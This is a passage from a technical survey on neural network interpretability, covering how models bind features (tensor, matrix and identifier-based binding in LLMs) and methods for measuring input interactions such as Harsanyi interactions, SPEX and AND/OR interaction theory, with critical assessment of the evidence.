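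Tensor binding combines two vectors $x$ and $y$ using Smolensky's product, $r = xy^\top$. Multiplying $r$ by $y$ recovers $x$ up to its length, since $ry = \lVert y\rVert^2 x$. Fitting the matrix $r$ into an ordinary activation vector requires a further projection to fewer dimensions.

Tensor and matrix binding have different formulas but can produce the same vectors. For a fixed role $y$, $xy^\top$ is linear in the filler $x$, and so is any linear projection of it. The projection therefore equals some matrix times $x$, with a different matrix for each role. Someone who sees only the vectors can't tell whether the network multiplied a filler by a role or applied a fixed matrix for each role.

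Reference binding spreads the information over several tokens. A token can carry a pointer to another token, for instance $t_i + A p_j$, where $p_j$ is a vector for position $j$. Alternatively, two tokens can carry matching identifiers, so that

$$A_{\text{id}}\, t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}\, t_j$$

for some matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ that extracts the identifier. This suits transformers, because "red square" and "blue circle" occupy different positions in a text and the model never has to add them into one vector. To use the link, however, the model has to compare identifiers at two positions, and attention can do that because its scores multiply features at one position by features at another.

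### Identifiers in language models

References have the strongest causal evidence of the three classes. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models from the LLaMA and Pythia families short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model links "Alice" to "France" by adding a vector for a shared identifier to each word's activation, and links "Bob" to "Thailand" with a different identifier. Each identifier's vector would have one version for people and another for countries. Under this proposal, each activation is a sum, $f(\text{entity}) + b(k)$ or $f'(\text{attribute}) + b'(k)$, where $k$ is the number of the pair.

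To test this, they estimated the difference between the two identifier vectors for countries by averaging over 500 texts, so that the effects of particular countries canceled out. They added the difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original text was 99 to 100 per cent before the swap. Swapping the identifiers of only the countries, or of only the people, reduced it to between 0 and 3 per cent. Swapping both restored it to at least 97 per cent, as the proposal predicts, because the pairs match again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

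The identifiers also worked across tasks. In texts with three pairs from a task about capitals, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 per cent with identifiers from a task about favorite foods and 71 per cent with ones from a task about colored shapes, compared with 88 per cent with the capitals task's own identifiers and 31 per cent with random directions. But models don't always use this mechanism. On a multiple-choice task, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions seemed to bind each option directly to its letter, storing both in the same activations.

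In this scheme, the model stores a binding by addition but looks it up with a non-additive operation. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that attention heads perform this lookup by comparing the identifiers, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) later located binding features in the space where attention compares queries and keys.

### Retrieval from longer lists

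Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, went beyond two or three pairs and tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all ten of their tasks on two of the models and two tasks on the other seven.

Earlier work had suggested that models use order. To answer "What does Ann love?", a model locates Ann in the second clause and retrieves the food from that clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism and add two others. A lexical mechanism retrieves the food bound to the name "Ann". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has found. The reflexive mechanism makes sense because the activation at a token in these models can't depend on later text. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so a search for "tea"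 can't find "Tim" directly.

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the experiment needed a case where their answers differ. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. The researchers replaced the activation vector at the last token with the one from a second run, which used the text "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asked about Ann. The model should then answer "jam" if the transplanted vector means "second clause", "ale" if it means "Ann", and "pie" if it points to "pie".

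With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20 per cent of answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many other answers came from neighboring groups, as if the model had lost its exact place. To see how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's logits, with a score for each candidate answer $i$:

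$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms pick out. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$ that is wider in the middle of the list. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95. A version with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for guessing evenly among the candidates.

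The formula adds up three separate effects and predicts the model's answers very well, even though it leaves out interactions that appear in the measured logits. For example, the lexical mechanism has more effect when it picks out a group near the one the positional mechanism picks out, and less when its group is near the one the reflexive mechanism picks out.

The lists came from templates, which makes the task easier than ordinary reading. When the researchers added as many as 10,000 tokens of filler text, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional mechanism became nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. This could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

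The facts in these lists also never change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines stories in which objects move between boxes, and finds that models tend to compute a box's contents when a question requires it, instead of tracking every box throughout the story. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a circuit that handles a swap between two boxes, but the paper tests only single swaps and one-token objects.

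It is also not obvious why training produces identifiers. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences of two entity–attribute pairs followed by one of the entities, then swapped the identifiers. In their standard transformer, the swap always changed the answer to the other entity's attribute. The rate fell to 23 per cent with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and to 44 per cent when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Li and Webb conclude that varied data leads a network to learn abstract identifiers by making shortcuts based on particular tokens less useful.

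An MLP with no attention, given the whole sequence at once, also reached 100 per cent. Attention therefore isn't necessary for learning something like an identifier, at least on a task this simple. Li and Webb don't know how the MLP implements it.

### Two objects on one token

Identifiers let a model keep objects on separate tokens, but a single token can also carry information about two objects. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. They trained linear classifiers to read the traits from the activations, along with a router that learned which classifier to use for each character at each token. One classifier specialized in the character being described and another in the previous character. The weights of these two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so "this character is brave" and "the previous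 character was brave" are largely separate directions. This resembles matrix binding, with the previous character in its own slot.

A classifier can read information that the model never uses, so Bogdan and Lindsey also transplanted activations between prompts. In a list where Bob follows Alice, changing what Bob's tokens encoded about the previous character affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?". The same change had almost no effect when the model had to name the tall character, even though Bob's tokens encoded that Alice was tall. This suggests that the model uses the slot to answer questions about which characters are neighbors, but makes little use of it to recall a neighbor's traits.

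This limitation matters for sentences that seem to require two bindings on the same token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about who prepares or consumes what, and several much larger models often failed too. Most models answered almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the combined sentences most consistently, but nobody has examined how they do this.

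### Do networks learn tensor products?

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at tensor products without anyone designing them to. The researchers choose a set of fillers and roles and train a separate model of the form

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to match the network's activations, where $\otimes$ is the tensor product and $W$ and $b$ resize the result to fit the network. They then put the model's output in place of the real activations and check whether the network behaves as before.

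The method works very well on simple tasks. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied it to recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The networks produced the right output 99.97 per cent of the time when given the approximation. Zhang and McCoy also tried to approximate language models' activations at the final period of sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The approximation explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in three language models, and more than 90 per cent in three models trained to produce sentence embeddings. The unexplained variance in the first three models could reflect a good deal of other structure, though the activation at a period does more than summarize the sentence.

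McCoy and colleagues report good approximations in seven language models. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. An approximation trained on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject still predicted the activations for sentences in which it was. It could not have done so if the network had an unrelated vector for each pairing of word and role.

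Together these results are good evidence that language models combine words and roles systematically, and the edit shows that this structure affects behavior. They are weaker evidence for tensor products in particular. $W$ can turn each role into its own matrix, so matrix binding with a fixed set of slots could fit just as well. The researchers also chose the roles in advance. There is even less evidence for other multiplicative schemes, such as holographic reduced representations, which remain proposals for language models.

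### Extra copies of a feature

Wattenberg and Viégas warn that binding could mislead researchers who search for features with SAEs. Suppose an attention layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, giving $t_i + A t_{i-1}$. A feature for toxic content then has two directions, $v_{\text{tox}}$ when the current token is toxic and $Av_{\text{tox}}$ when the previous one was. An SAE would list them as separate features without indicating that they represent the same property. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies "echo" features. With two slots, $m$ features become $2m$, and tensor binding could produce as many as $m^2$, many of them too rare for an SAE to find.

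Echo features could also make steering unreliable. A classifier trained on harmless final tokens might detect toxicity accurately through $Av_{\text{tox}}$. Subtracting that direction would leave $v_{\text{tox}}$ in place, so the model might still produce toxic text. Identifiers pose a different problem, because an identifier links two tokens in one text and need not correspond to any property of the input that an SAE entry could represent.

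Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural. They mention possible signs of the problem, such as SAE features that seem to split one concept by context, with one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. A stronger test would be to look for a single matrix that maps many features onto their copies. Finding one would also let researchers group the copies.

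Bogdan and Lindsey's results come close to providing that test. Each trait had two largely separate directions, as the echo account predicts. A single rotation would also preserve the similarities between traits, so if "brave" and "calm" were close in one slot, they would be equally close in the other. But the two patterns of similarity had a correlation of only 0.34. A rotation alone would therefore not match the copies in pairs, though a matrix that also stretches the space could still connect the slots.

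## How are interactions between inputs measured, and does a network use only a few?

Research on binding looks for structure inside a network. Researchers can also look for it by masking input variables, such as words or image patches, and recording how the output changes. The four-term formula for two features applies equally to two words. But three or four words may also matter jointly, so researchers need a definition that covers sets of any size. They also need a way to find the important sets without testing all $2^n$ sets in a text of $n$ words.

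### Harsanyi interactions

The economist John Harsanyi supplied such a definition in 1963, in work on how the members of a coalition might divide what they gain by cooperating. Let $v(T)$ be the network's output when the variables in the set $T$ are visible and a neutral stand-in masks the rest. The Harsanyi interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. The sum runs over every subset of $S$, from the empty set to $S$ itself, and the sign alternates with the size of the subset. For a single word, $I(S)$ is the word's effect when it appears alone. For a pair, it is the four-term formula. For three words $a$, $b$ and $c$, it is

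$$v(abc) - v(ab) - v(ac) - v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) - v(\emptyset),$$

which is the part of the joint effect that remains after one subtracts the effects of the single words and the pairs.

An invented film-review model gives a score of −0.5 for "not" alone, 2 for "good" alone, −1.5 for "not good", and 0 when neither word is present. The interaction between the two words is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3. The two single-word effects and the interaction (−0.5, 2 and −3) add up to the phrase's score of −1.5.

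Popular explanation methods give each word a single number, so they don't report the −3 separately. That number is often the word's Shapley value, which also comes from game theory. To compute it, you reveal the words one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each word causes. "Not" changes the score by −0.5 if it is revealed first and by −3.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is −2. "Good" adds 2 if it is revealed first and subtracts 1 if it is revealed second, so its value is 0.5. A program that gave "not" −2 points and "good" 0.5 points, with no interaction between them, would have the same Shapley values. This is because a Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, a general rule that Harsanyi proved and that Li and Zhang (2023) restate in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of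 DNNs*. Here each word receives −1.5, half of the −3.

### Weights, derivatives and coalitions

Neural Interaction Detection, which Tsang and other colleagues introduced in 2017, infers interactions from the weights of a trained network, so it needs no masking. It looks for neurons in the first hidden layer that receive strong weights from several inputs. To score a set of inputs, it takes the smallest absolute weight connecting those inputs to each neuron and multiplies it by the neuron's possible influence on the output, which it calculates by multiplying the absolute weights of the later layers. It then adds these products over all neurons. Ranking each neuron's inputs by weight yields a short list of candidate sets, so the search takes little computation.

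However, weights show only where inputs could interact. The neuron ReLU(a + b) would get a positive score, even though its output is just a + b when each input is 0 or 1. The method also misses interactions between inputs that first meet in a later layer, and it suits fully connected networks better than transformers, which apply the same weights at every token position.

Integrated Hessians, which Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee proposed in 2020, uses second derivatives. The second derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$ measures how fast the effect of one input changes as the other changes. The method averages it along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

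$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

For $f = x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Hessians gives an interaction of ¼. Counting the pair in both orders gives ½, and the method credits the other ½ to the two inputs separately. Harsanyi's formula gives 1, so the two methods' values aren't comparable even on a simple product. Integrated Hessians requires second derivatives at many points along the path and measures only pairwise interactions. It also doesn't work directly on ReLU networks, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere, so users replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation.

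Shapley interaction indices extend the Shapley value from single variables to sets. The oldest version gives a pair its own Harsanyi interaction plus a share of every larger interaction that contains it: half of each triple, a third of each set of four, and so on. Later versions divide the larger interactions differently, or choose the values that best predict the output using only sets up to a fixed size. The computation for all of them grows quickly because there are so many sets. Among 100 words there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of such methods at about 20 input variables.

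### Reaching long inputs

SPEX gets past that limit by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes the output as a sum of Fourier terms,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, F(T),$$

in which each term changes sign according to whether an odd or even number of the variables in $T$ are visible. For a pair, $F(T)$ is a quarter of the four-term difference, averaged over all the ways of masking the other words.

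SPEX runs the network on a set of masks chosen so that the unknown coefficients fall into groups and only the sum of each group can be observed. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one large one. SPEX then shifts all the masks by a known pattern. Whether this flips a coefficient's sign depends on which variables belong to it, so the sequence of flips over several shifts identifies the variables of the large coefficient. The small coefficients in the group act as noise, which SPEX corrects for with a code designed for noisy communication channels.

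Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting the network's output on 10,000 random masks per input. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. LIME, the comparison method, fits a separate effect for each variable and adds them up. The network was a small sentiment classifier for the film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the two question-answering tasks.

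| Input | Additive (LIME) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Film review, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Film review, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film review, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Paragraph with arithmetic question, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Paragraph with arithmetic question, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Articles with multi-step question, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Articles with multi-step question, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

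The perfect score for the shortest reviews means little, because SPEX used at least 16,000 runs there, enough to cover most or all of the possible masks. The additive column also shows how much of the output's variance comes from interactions. Fourier terms are uncorrelated over random masks, so the variance divides exactly among them, and whatever single variables can't explain must come from interactions. In the longest reviews, single words account for about 59 per cent of the variance and interactions for the other 41 per cent. On the short multi-step questions, where the answer depends on combining sentences, interactions account for about 62 per cent. These shares describe texts with about half of their words missing and could differ for intact text.

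SPEX recovers most of the interaction share on the short multi-step questions (49 of 62 points) but only 12 of 41 points on the longest reviews. Its formulas for those reviews contain an average of about 82 terms, compared with 370 for the shortest reviews. The missing 29 points may consist of many interactions too small for the algorithm to detect, so the shorter formulas don't prove that the network uses fewer interactions in longer texts.

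Even so, the interactions it finds can be useful. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

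SPEX needs between about 16,000 and 43,000 runs per input at its standard setting. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a second regularity. When a large set of variables had a strong coefficient, the sets one variable smaller usually did too. For the sets with the strongest coefficients in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, more than 80 per cent of these smaller sets were also among the strongest.

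Decision trees learn such hierarchies easily, because they split on one variable and then on a second within each branch. ProxySPEX masks the input at random, fits many small trees to the network's outputs, and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. Butler and colleagues tested it on reviews and paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. Its predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate than those of an additive model, and about 200 coefficients were enough for nearly full accuracy on the two tasks where they checked this.

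The shortcut fails when a strong interaction has no strong subsets. XOR is the simplest case, since neither variable has any effect on average and only the pair matters. The trees performed poorly in simulations with ten randomly chosen five-way interactions and no lower-order terms. The evidence for hierarchy is also limited to inputs that a sparse formula describes well, because it comes from SPEX fits that explained more than 90 per cent of the variance.

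The same method works on anything a researcher can switch off. Butler and colleagues applied it to 96 attention heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in later layers. Other researchers have applied Harsanyi's subset formula to SAE features.

### AND rules, OR rules and universal matching

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has built a much more ambitious theory on Harsanyi's formula, in more than 30 papers by its own count. The theory treats each interaction as an AND rule that the network follows. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" form a set $S$ that means "calm down" and contributes $I(S)$ to the network's output. Masking any one of the three words removes that contribution.

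Some patterns follow an OR rule instead of an AND rule. In "this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to signal a bad review. Li and Zhang therefore define OR interactions, which contribute as soon as any member of the set is visible. Without them, simple patterns can look complicated. Suppose a network recognizes sky when at least one of ten patches is blue. This is a single OR interaction, but Harsanyi's formula turns it into 1,023 AND interactions, all equal in magnitude.

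The theory's central result is called universal matching. For every set $T$ of visible variables,

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I(S),$$

so adding up the interactions whose members are all visible gives the network's exact output, however one masks the input. A similar equation holds for a mixture of AND and OR interactions. The group presents this as a guarantee that interactions faithfully represent the network's inference patterns.

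The equation holds for any function. With ten variables there are 1,024 possible masks, and Harsanyi's formula converts the 1,024 outputs into 1,024 interactions without losing information. This works as well for a table of random numbers as for a trained network, so universal matching provides no evidence about how a network works. The theory's empirical claims are that nearly all the interactions are close to zero and that the large ones recur from one input to the next.

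The group has raised a related objection to other methods. Reviewing earlier work in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. They defend their own theory on the grounds that it combines matching on every mask with sparsity, transfer between inputs, and a consistent contribution to the same category. That defense is reasonable, but it means the other three properties must provide the evidence that the network uses the same patterns.

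### When must interactions be sparse?

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that interactions are sparse under three conditions. No interaction may involve more than some number $M$ of variables. The network's average output must rise, or at least not fall, as more variables become visible. And its confidence must not collapse under masking. To make the last condition precise, let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the output, relative to a fully masked input, averaged over all masks that leave $m$ variables visible. Then for any smaller number $m'$,

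$$\bar u^{(m')} \ge \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p} \bar u^{(m)}$$

for some constant $p$. If $p$ is 1, hiding half of the variables can at most halve the average output. If $p$ is 1.5, at least 35 per cent of it must remain.

These conditions limit the interactions because the averages depend on them directly. A random set of $m$ visible variables contains any particular set of $k$ variables with probability $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. If $A^{(k)}$ is the sum of all interactions of order $k$ (those with $k$ members), then

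$$\bar u^{(m)} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A^{(k)}.$$

The conditions require this curve to rise without rising too steeply, and Ren and colleagues deduce that each $A^{(k)}$ grows at most roughly like $n^p$. The remaining step is a count. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of the order-$k$ interactions that survives when positive and negative ones cancel. Their absolute sizes then add up to $|A^{(k)}|/|\eta|$, so the number that exceed a threshold $\tau$ is at most

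$$\frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta|}.$$

The total number of sets grows exponentially with $n$, while this bound grows roughly like a power of $n$, provided $\eta$ isn't tiny. The requirement on $\eta$ is in effect a fourth condition, because the other three don't prevent large positive and negative interactions from canceling almost completely.

The group also lists cases where sparsity fails: outputs that contain random noise, long OR rules, periodic functions, and tasks that depend on every input, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. This last kind of task also shows that a network can use few interactions by one measure and many by another. A function of ten variables that equals 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of them are visible needs only one Fourier term, but it has 1,023 Harsanyi interactions, the largest of them 1,024 times the size of the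 output. An AND of ten variables has a single Harsanyi interaction but needs all 1,024 Fourier terms.

### How strong is the evidence for sparsity?

Ren and colleagues first studied small networks for images, tables and 3D point clouds, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and PointNet++. They called an interaction salient if it was more than 5 per cent of the size of the largest interaction for that input. In every network, a few interactions were large, and the strengths of the others decreased quickly.

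They then tested three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words in each sentence as the variables. On average, 29, 51 and 30 of the 1,024 possible interactions were salient, far below the proof's upper bounds of 198, 293 and 184. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the sentences met the condition that average output rises with visibility, and the estimates of $p$ ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5. Sentences that failed the condition had more salient interactions, about 66 instead of 30 in Aquila-7B, but these were still a small minority of the 1,024.

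These results show real sparsity in short, controlled inputs. They rely only on AND interactions, so the option of mixing AND and OR rules, which was added later, can't explain them. But the group's counts include the effects of single words, which it calls first-order interactions, so as many as ten of the 30 or 50 may involve no combination. The threshold for salience also depends on the largest interaction, so one very large interaction raises it for all the others. In principle, 974 effects just below the threshold could add up to almost 49 times the largest one. The rapid fall in strength makes that unlikely, but counting salient interactions is still a weaker test than predicting outputs from them, as Kang and colleagues did.

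In this test, the condition on the order of interactions excluded only one of the 1,024 interactions, because the researchers set $M$ to 9 with ten variables.

Testing only ten variables is a severe restriction. Harsanyi's formula takes 1,024 runs of the network for ten variables, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30, so researchers choose ten words or patches and never mask the rest. If an unchosen word interacts with chosen ones, its influence is included in their measured effects, so a three-way interaction can look like a two-way one. More importantly, the theorem is about how the number of interactions grows with $n$, which tests at one value of $n$ can't measure. The best evidence on long inputs, from SPEX and ProxySPEX, supports a weaker conclusion, that a few dozen to a few hundred terms explain much of the output but leave a large part unexplained on long texts.

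These papers offer less support for the second empirical claim, that interactions transfer between inputs. In PointNet++, a network that classifies 3D shapes, the combination of a light and a front wheel usually raised the output across different motorbikes. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work by their group that found substantial overlap between inputs of the same category. They also argue that transfer follows from sparsity, because otherwise the network would have to encode a huge number of patterns. But a few interactions per input could still add up to a very large number over millions of inputs, so this argument doesn't prove transfer.

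### What counts as a missing word?

Every $v(T)$ depends on what replaces the masked variables. In the "not good" example, if a different stand-in for "not" made the model score "good" at 3 instead of 2, the interaction would change from −3 to −4, even though the network is the same. Kang and colleagues used a token for unknown words. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a mask token for text and the average color for images. The group's study of legal judgments used baseline values learned by an earlier method, which defines the best baseline partly by how sparse it makes the interactions, so the sparsity measured with such a baseline is partly a result of that choice.

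Harsanyi interactions are especially sensitive to how words are masked. The formula for the interaction between two words in a ten-word input compares the network's outputs on four inputs, all with the other eight words masked, and the network may behave oddly on such inputs. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the ways of masking the other words, so it depends less on inputs that are mostly masked.

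Noise causes a related problem because a Harsanyi interaction of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs, so independent errors in them accumulate. At order 10, the variance of the error is 1,024 times that of a single output. Kang and colleagues criticize the AND formula for this reason, and report that their own earlier algorithm, which relied on it, failed in practice. Fourier terms don't amplify noise, and one can still compute AND interactions from them.

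Zhang's group had already acknowledged the problem in 2023. Li and Zhang's remedy lets each output shift slightly, typically by up to 5 per cent of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs, if the shift makes the interactions sparser. This suppresses noise but can also remove small, real interactions.

### Choosing between AND and OR

Adding OR rules solves the blue-sky problem, but researchers must then divide each output into a part that AND rules explain and a part that OR rules explain. The network's outputs don't determine this division, so Li and Zhang choose the one that minimizes the total absolute size of all the interactions, on the principle that the simplest explanation is best.

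This rule doesn't always single out one answer, as the four "not good" scores show. In one account, "not" contributes −0.5 and "good" contributes 2, with −3 added when both appear. In another, "not" contributes −2.5 and "good" contributes 0, with −1 added when both appear and 2 added when at least one appears. Both accounts reproduce all four scores exactly, and in both the absolute sizes add up to 5.5. But "good" has an effect of its own only in the first account, and the main interaction is a negative AND in the first and a positive OR in the second.

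The problem is serious in real networks too. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (2024), Chen, Lou and colleagues from Zhang's group ran the procedure twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different starting values. They kept the 100 strongest interactions of each type from each run, and the two sets overlapped by only 21 per cent. Since the network and input were identical, most of the difference must come from the method.

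They respond by analyzing several networks trained for the same task and looking for divisions that yield interactions the networks share. They argue that shared interactions are more likely to be real, while interactions found in only one network may be overfitted patterns. This reduces the ambiguity, but an explanation of one network should include its peculiarities, and an interaction that only one network has may be what an auditor needs to find. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the divisions are chosen to make the networks agree.

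### Training and overfitting

The group has also used interactions to study how networks learn. Ren and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG, BERT and a point-cloud network on six datasets and measured the strength of interactions of each order during training. For images, they used ten random patches as variables. They counted an interaction as salient if its strength exceeded 3 per cent of the average change in output between an unmasked and a fully masked input.

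Before training, interactions of medium order dominated. During the first phase of training, medium and high orders faded and low orders grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of gradually increasing order. The second phase began at about the time the gap between training and test error started to widen, the usual sign of overfitting. This timing is the most convincing part of the result, because the error gap doesn't depend on how one defines an interaction.

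The mathematical explanation is less well supported. It treats training as fitting a fixed set of interactions while random noise gradually declines. Noise affects high-order interactions most, so the network learns them last. The theoretical curves match the measured ones well, but the researchers took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the noise level at each stage to give the best match. The match therefore shows only that declining noise could produce the pattern.

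Cheng and colleagues go further and propose that interactions which carry over to new data are mostly low-order, with strength declining as order rises, while those that don't carry over cluster at medium orders. They found this medium-order clustering in the interactions that networks gained while overfitting, and in those that appeared when they added random noise to a trained network's weights or made small adversarial changes to its inputs.

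The noise experiments are weaker evidence than the overfitting experiment. Ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one and ten sets of nine, so any disturbance that spreads evenly over all sets will peak at the middle sizes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes only the overall distribution and can't be used to determine whether a particular interaction will carry over.

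### Legal judgments

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), the group examined legal judgments by four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them specialized in law. For each task, the researchers took 100 cases, and two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases in each. Sixteen experts and volunteers then labeled every phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden, for instance because it described someone else's actions. An AND interaction counted as reliable only if it included a relevant phrase and no forbidden one, while an OR interaction counted as reliable in proportion to its share of relevant phrases.

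By this measure, more than half of the interaction effects were unreliable, even when the models' judgments were correct. In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. The model SaulLM correctly judged that Andy had committed assault, but only 41.5 per cent of its interaction effects were reliable, compared with 44.5 per cent for BAI-Law, the other legal model. In SaulLM, "with a shovel" added 0.93 to the score for "assault" and "death" subtracted 1.04, although both concern Bob.

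Those percentages should be compared with chance. In this case the experts labeled four phrases relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden. If effects fell at random, 40 per cent of those on single phrases would count as reliable, and 31 per cent of those on pairs would under the AND rule. SaulLM's 41.5 per cent is therefore close to what a model with no legal understanding might score, yet SaulLM gave the right answer. Either it reached that answer with largely irrelevant rules, or the measure doesn't capture how it used the text.

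There is good reason to doubt the measure. The AND effect of "death" alone compares an input in which "death" is the only visible phrase of the ten with one in which all ten are masked. A careful reader of the first input couldn't tell who killed whom, and so might also find "assault" less likely after seeing "death". In the full text, other interactions can correct that first impression. The study found that positive and negative effects canceled more than 60 per cent of the total interaction strength, and interpreted this as a sign of ambiguity in the models' judgments. But one would also expect such cancellation from a model whose interpretation changes as more of the text becomes visible.

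A simpler experiment in the same study is better evidence of unfairness. In a robbery case, the researchers changed only the victim's occupation. With "a judge", "a lawyer" or "a policeman", SaulLM's verdict was robbery. With "a programmer" or "a volunteer", it changed to "not mentioned". The victim's job shouldn't affect the verdict. This test compares complete texts, so its result doesn't depend on a masking baseline or on how one divides the output between AND and OR rules.

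## How does an MLP layer combine features?

Masking words can show that a network combines them, but not how. In a transformer, much of the combining happens in the MLP layers. Each MLP neuron receives a weighted sum of feature strengths, so any interaction between features comes from the function the neuron applies to that sum.

### Thresholds and gates

The AND neuron described earlier, ReLU(a + b − 1), extends to more features. For example, ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is a three-way AND. The logic is exact only when every strength is 0 or 1. In the two-feature neuron, a single feature with a strength of 2 produces the same output as two features with a strength of 1.

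Many current language models use gated neurons instead. In the common SwiGLU design, each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream $h$, with weights $w$ and $v$, and multiplies them:

$$(w\cdot h)\times \mathrm{Swish}(v\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so Swish(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. Suppose $w$ reads only feature $a$ and $v$ reads only feature $b$. The output is 0 when either feature is absent and 0.73 when both have strength 1, so it comes entirely from the interaction between them. Unlike the ReLU neuron, this neuron stays at 0 when $a$ is present alone, however strong $a$ is.

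### More ANDs than neurons

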